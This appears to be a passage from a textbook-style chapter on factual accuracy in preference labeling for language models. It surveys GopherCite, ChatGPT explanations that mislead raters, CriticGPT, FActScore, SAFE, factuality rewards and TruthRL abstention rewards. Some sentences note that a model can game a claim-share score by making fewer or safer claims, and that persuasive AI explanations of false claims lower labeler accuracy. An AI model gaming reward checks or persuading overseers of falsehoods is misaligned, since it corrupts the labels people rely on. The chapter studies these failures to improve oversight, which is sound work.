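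*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) narrowed the labeler's task further. Its system, DeepMind's GopherCite, backed each answer with a single quotation, which the software required to match the source word for word. Raters judged whether the answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it, much as Sparrow's raters did later. GopherCite's answers met both criteria on 80% of short factual questions and 67% of questions that called for an explanation. When the system declined to answer the 30% of questions on which its answers had the lowest reward scores, those figures rose to more than 90% and 80%.

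These scores measure whether an answer is supported, and a supported answer can still be false. Menick and colleagues also gave GopherCite the TruthfulQA questions and had raters judge the same answers in two ways. Raters who saw the quotations found 59.3% of the answers plausible and supported. When raters instead saw the benchmark's lists of correct and incorrect answers, they found only 22.4% truthful. At least 36.9% of the answers were therefore rated plausible and supported but not truthful. The underlying model, Gopher, answered truthfully 31.0% of the time without quoting anything, although its answers were less often informative.

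GopherCite answered "wings" when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, and quoted the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it said they burn them, and quoted a page about the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. The raters' comments suggest that they knew these claims weren't literally true. Requiring a quote makes a true answer difficult here, because there may be no web page stating that Red Bull does not make people grow wings. TruthfulQA has many questions that invite false answers like these, so the gap between how often answers are supported and how often they are true is probably smaller on ordinary questions.

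A quotation can mislead a labeler even on an ordinary question. For example, if a bridge closed for repairs and reopened in 1911, a page might say that it "opened to traffic in 1911", and a labeler who saw only those words would accept 1911 as the year it first opened. Other true claims have no short quotation to support them, such as Menick and colleagues' example that no US president was ever an AI researcher. Labelers who insist on a quotation could therefore teach a reward model to favor claims that are easy to quote.

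### AI explanations

An AI system can also read the sources for the labeler and give a verdict. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* compares this with having people read the sources themselves. Crowdworkers had written the claims used in the study to fool other people, and half of the claims were false. Each of the 80 participants judged 20 claims. One group saw only the claim. Each of the other four groups also saw either ten Wikipedia passages, an explanation ChatGPT had written from those passages, both, or ChatGPT's arguments for and against the claim.

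Participants were right 59% of the time without help, 73% with the passages and 74% with the explanation. They were also much faster with the explanation, taking about one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But ChatGPT's verdict was wrong on 22% of the claims, and on those, participants were less accurate with its explanation than without help.

| What participants saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT's explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
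|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

These errors are especially harmful in preference data because they all err in the same direction. If three labelers see the same wrong explanation and each has a 35% chance of rejecting it, a majority vote is right only 28% of the time. If they saw passages instead of the explanation, the vote would be right 56% of the time.

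On these figures, explanations produce better labels on average than passages do when the AI is right about more than roughly 70% of claims. Current models would probably exceed that on claims like these. But if their mistakes cluster in a few subjects, most labels on those subjects could still be wrong, and the reward model would learn from those labels.

Showing arguments for both sides is a simple form of debate, which Nakano and colleagues and Menick and colleagues both suggest as a remedy for one-sided evidence. Compared with showing a single explanation, it helped labelers when that explanation was wrong but hurt their performance when it was right, because ChatGPT could often argue persuasively for a false claim. Sometimes its argument for the wrong side included evidence for the right one. For example, its case against the true claim that Neptune has more than 13 moons included the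 fact that Neptune has 14.

Each group had only 16 people, and the version of ChatGPT was from 2023. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes, but they might be harder to spot. People who correctly rejected a wrong explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself, and a better model would contradict itself less often.

### AI critics

A critic model gives the labeler a list of possible faults instead of a verdict. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, to quote parts of an answer and explain what was wrong with them.

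To train the critic, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and a reward model learned from the rankings. Since the contractors already knew about the bug, they could easily tell which critiques had found it, so the altered code worked much like gold items. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse.

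Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers came from the pool of contractors who helped train ChatGPT and had a median of five years' Python experience. They typically spent about 50 minutes on each answer and could run the code and consult reference manuals, but this was evidently not enough. McAleese and colleagues noticed that some reviewers didn't know the particular software library.

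Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's critique wrote more thorough critiques than reviewers working alone. Their critiques contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's own, but more than those of reviewers working alone.

The team then ran the critic on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a labeler had rated "flawless". Most of these answers did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer judged that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second labeler gave "flawless" answers a similarly low rating 6% of the time.

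The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only the answers that the critic flagged, while the 6% covers "flawless" answers in general. If the critic flagged half of the answers, it would have exposed problems in 12% of all the answers, twice the rate of an ordinary second review. If it flagged a quarter, the rates would be equal. The reviewers had read the critique before deciding, and some may have accepted a problem that wasn't real.

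False alarms matter because most answers may be sound. Suppose 10 of 100 answers contain a serious error, and a critic flags 80% of those and 20% of the rest. It would flag eight faulty answers and 18 sound ones, so a labeler who trusted every critique would penalize more than twice as many sound answers as faulty ones.

McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more points caught more bugs but also contained more false alarms. They could adjust the balance by searching for longer or shorter critiques, but they did not know which balance would produce the best labels. They also did not train a chatbot on labels made with a critic's help, which would have been expensive. They warn that critics could introduce consistent biases.

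The Skywork-Reward-V2 experiment came closer to such a test, but it gave labelers AI tools and search engines together.

### Checking one claim at a time

Labelers can easily overlook one false detail in a long answer. FActScore, a method from 2023, deals with this by scoring each detail separately:

1. A language model splits the answer into short claims, called atomic facts, that each contain one piece of information.
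2. A search finds relevant passages in a chosen source, usually Wikipedia.
3. A person or a model decides whether the source supports each claim.
4. The score is the share of claims that the source supports.

The sentence "The steel bridge opened in 1909 and replaced a ferry that sank in a flood" makes at least four claims: the bridge is steel, it opened in 1909, it replaced a ferry, and the ferry sank in a flood. If only the flood is invented, three of the four listed claims are true and the sentence scores 75%. A labeler might not question the flood when reading the full sentence, but would see only that claim when checking it separately.

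*Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), by researchers at Google DeepMind, introduced SAFE, which automates the whole process and uses web search instead of a fixed source. SAFE rewrites each claim to make sense alone, for example by replacing "it" with the name of the bridge, and then drops claims irrelevant to the question. For each remaining claim, a language model runs several Google searches and decides whether the results support it.

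SAFE's verdicts matched those of crowdworkers on 72% of about 16,000 claims. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE to be right in 76. If that sample is typical, the disagreements include crowdworker errors on at least 21% of all the claims and SAFE errors on up to 7%. The researchers did not examine claims where SAFE and the crowdworkers agreed, so these figures leave out errors that both made, such as those caused by a popular misconception.

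Some evidence also suggests that splitting answers into atomic facts itself helps. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues ranked answers by how many errors an automated checker found, and compared the ranking with one based on human annotations. The rank correlation was 0.34 when the checker judged atomic facts and 0.25 when it judged whole sentences. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.34 means that the checker and the people agreed on which of two answers had more errors about 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

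Scoring an answer by the share of its claims that are correct also gives every claim equal weight, so a wrong dose of medicine counts no more than a wrong middle name. A model can raise this score by making fewer or safer claims, so FActScore originally penalized answers with fewer than ten claims.

### A separate reward for factual prompts

A developer can use an automated checker to reward factual accuracy directly and leave labelers to judge everything else. Lin and colleagues developed a method for this after running a small experiment, which suggested that more accurate training data does not always produce a more accurate model.

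Researchers had a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model write short biographies, both from memory and using retrieved passages. The passages raised the share of correct claims from 39.1% to 55.4%. They then trained the model on these biographies in several ways and tested it without the passages.

| Training | Correct claims in the model's biographies |
|---|---|
| None | 39.1% |
| Imitating biographies written from memory | 37.9% |
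| Imitating biographies written with passages | 35.7% |
| Preferring its more accurate biographies from memory to its less accurate ones | 41.6% |
| Preferring biographies written with passages to ones written from memory | 23.5% |

The biographies written with passages were more accurate, so a labeler who checked the facts would usually have been right to prefer them. Yet training the model to prefer them made it much less accurate. Lin and colleagues think this happened because the biographies contained facts the model did not know, which taught it to state details beyond its knowledge. Schulman had described the same danger in training a model by imitation.

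Accurate labels can therefore backfire when the preferred answers come from a better-informed writer. Comparing answers that the policy wrote seems safer. This experiment used DPO, which trains the policy directly on the pairs. RLHF may be less affected, because its reward model scores answers that the policy wrote.

For the full method, Lin and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to identify prompts that called for factual knowledge, such as a request for a history of coffee, but not one for a story about a pig who goes to the moon. For each factual prompt, an automated checker scored several of the model's answers by their share of correct claims, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a preference pair. The team mixed these pairs with a larger set based on how well answers followed instructions. The model also generated those ratings, so no human labelers compared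 answers at this stage.

The model's biographies contained an average of 24.6 correct claims and 35.0 false ones with the instruction-following pairs alone. The full method, which also changed the examples the model imitated, produced 25.9 correct claims and 28.5 false ones. The share of correct claims also rose on two other sets of factual prompts, from 41.6% to 48.7% and from 52.9% to 58.9%. An automated judge found the two models about equally good at following instructions.

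The improvement was modest, since more than half of the claims in the biographies were still false. The test and the reward both split answers into claims and checked them against retrieved text, so errors common to both could make the gains look larger than they were.

The method avoids the hardest conflicts instead of resolving them. Lin and colleagues discarded a factual pair if the two answers differed by more than half a point on a five-point scale for following instructions. This rule might exclude a pair such as the lively bridge text with the invented flood and the dull but accurate one.

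Deciding which sentences to check can introduce errors. When the researchers tried using a classifier to skip sentences that made no factual claim, such as "Of course", accuracy fell. The classifier also skipped real claims, including one that the Commodore 64 computer "was succeeded by the Commodore 128".

### Rewarding the model for admitting ignorance

A verifier that rewards only right answers encourages a model to guess, just as many tests do. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a different reward on questions with known answers. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 1, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the model is more likely than not to be right. They compared this with a reward that takes away a point for abstentions as well as wrong answers.

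The researchers trained Llama 3.1, in its 8-billion-parameter version, to answer questions with the help of retrieved web pages.

| Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 7.7% | 43.5% |
| Imitating correct answers | 50.7% | 0% | 49.3% |
| Two-way reward | 60.3% | 0.2% | 39.5% |
| Three-way reward | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |

Compared with the two-way reward, the three-way reward halved the share of wrong answers but also lowered the share of correct ones by 3.7 percentage points. On a subset of questions that almost no method could answer, the model abstained 84.5% of the time, while some other methods gave wrong answers to nearly all of them.

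The value of an abstention controls how cautious the model becomes. If abstaining earns a points, answering scores higher on average when the model's chance of being right is above (1 + a)/2. That threshold is 25% when a is −0.5 and 75% when a is 0.5. In the experiment, the abstention rate rose as expected, from 15.4% at −0.5 to 24.0% at 0 and 33.7% at 0.5. Labelers also set this value, though less explicitly, whenever they compare "I don't know" with a guess.

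The results also depended heavily on the verifier. Wei and colleagues measured truthfulness as the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The score was 37.2 with a language model as the verifier and −3.6 with a simple rule-based one. With the rule-based verifier, 3.6% of answers were wrong, which implies that the model gave essentially no correct answers and abstained about 96% of the time.

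A likely reason is that the rules rejected correct answers with unexpected wording. This can ruin the training even if the verifier never approves a false answer. If an answer has probability p of being correct, and the verifier recognizes a correct answer with probability q, answering is better than abstaining only when p × q is above one half. A model that is right 80% of the time would do better to abstain if the verifier recognized just 60% of its correct answers, since 0.8 × 0.6 is 0.48.

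The language model was a better verifier, but it was instructed to assume that the reference answer was always correct. If the reference answer gave the wrong date for the bridge, such as 1911, training would reward that date and penalize the right one. The researchers scored the trained model with three language models as judges and got similar results, between 35.6 and 39.7. A quirk of one judge is therefore unlikely to explain the results, but comparing the judges can't reveal mistakes in the reference answers, because all three used them.

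The verifier also doesn't check how the model reached its answer. When one model was asked how many times the singer Lizzo had won the Grammy for Album of the Year, it answered zero because none of the documents mentioned a win. The judge correctly accepted the answer, but the same reasoning would give a wrong answer whenever the search missed the relevant page. In one version, adding a separate reward for good reasoning raised the reasoning score from 56.6 to 59.1 but lowered truthfulness from 37.2 to 36.1.

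Another option is to have the model state its confidence. Wei and colleagues contrast their method with RLCR (2026), which rewards an answer by:

```
r = correct − (c − correct)²
```

One scoring rule gives the policy a reward of 2c × correct − c², where c is its stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong date earns −0.81 at 90% confidence but only −0.01 at 10%. The policy does best on average by stating its true chance of being right, p, which earns an average of p². Since p² is never negative, the policy always has an incentive to answer, and its stated confidence shows users when the answer is a guess. This rule could correct a reward model's preference for unwarranted confidence without also teaching the policy to stay silent.

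### Rubrics for facts

Most requests have no single reference answer, but a rubric can include factual criteria, such as "gives 1909 as the opening year" or "mentions no events that did not happen". An expert can look up the date once, while writing the rubric, and a language model can then apply that criterion to thousands of answers. With preference pairs, a labeler may have to check the facts again for every pair.

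But specific criteria work best for errors the expert has anticipated, and the expert can't anticipate every falsehood. A criterion about the opening year will not catch an invented flood. The general criterion would, but only if the grader can tell that the flood never happened, so the original problem remains.

Rubric writers must also decide how much weight to give accuracy relative to other qualities. Suppose the lively text about the bridge earns 2 points for style and 2 for being ready to print, while the accurate one earns points only for containing no invented events. The accurate text scores higher only if accuracy is worth more than 4 points. A rubric that awards a point for every correct fact would encourage filler, as the FactGRPO reward does.

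### Testing the source, critic or verifier

All of these methods shift trust from the labeler to something else that can be wrong: a web page, an AI critic, a reference answer or the expert who wrote a rubric. Its mistakes may also affect far more labels than those of one careless labeler, who judges only some of the pairs, because a faulty verifier can give the wrong reward every time the same kind of question comes up.

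A second check helps only if it can catch what the first one missed. If a critic misses 20% of false claims and a labeler independently misses half of those, 10% get through. If the labeler trusts the critic, or both rely on the same mistaken web page, all 20% get through.

Developers can test the tools with deliberate errors, much as they test labelers with gold items. They could show labelers a real quotation that doesn't support the answer, or a persuasive explanation that reaches the wrong verdict, and count how many accept it. They could also give a verifier correct answers with unusual wording, and have someone check a random sample of its reference answers against independent sources.
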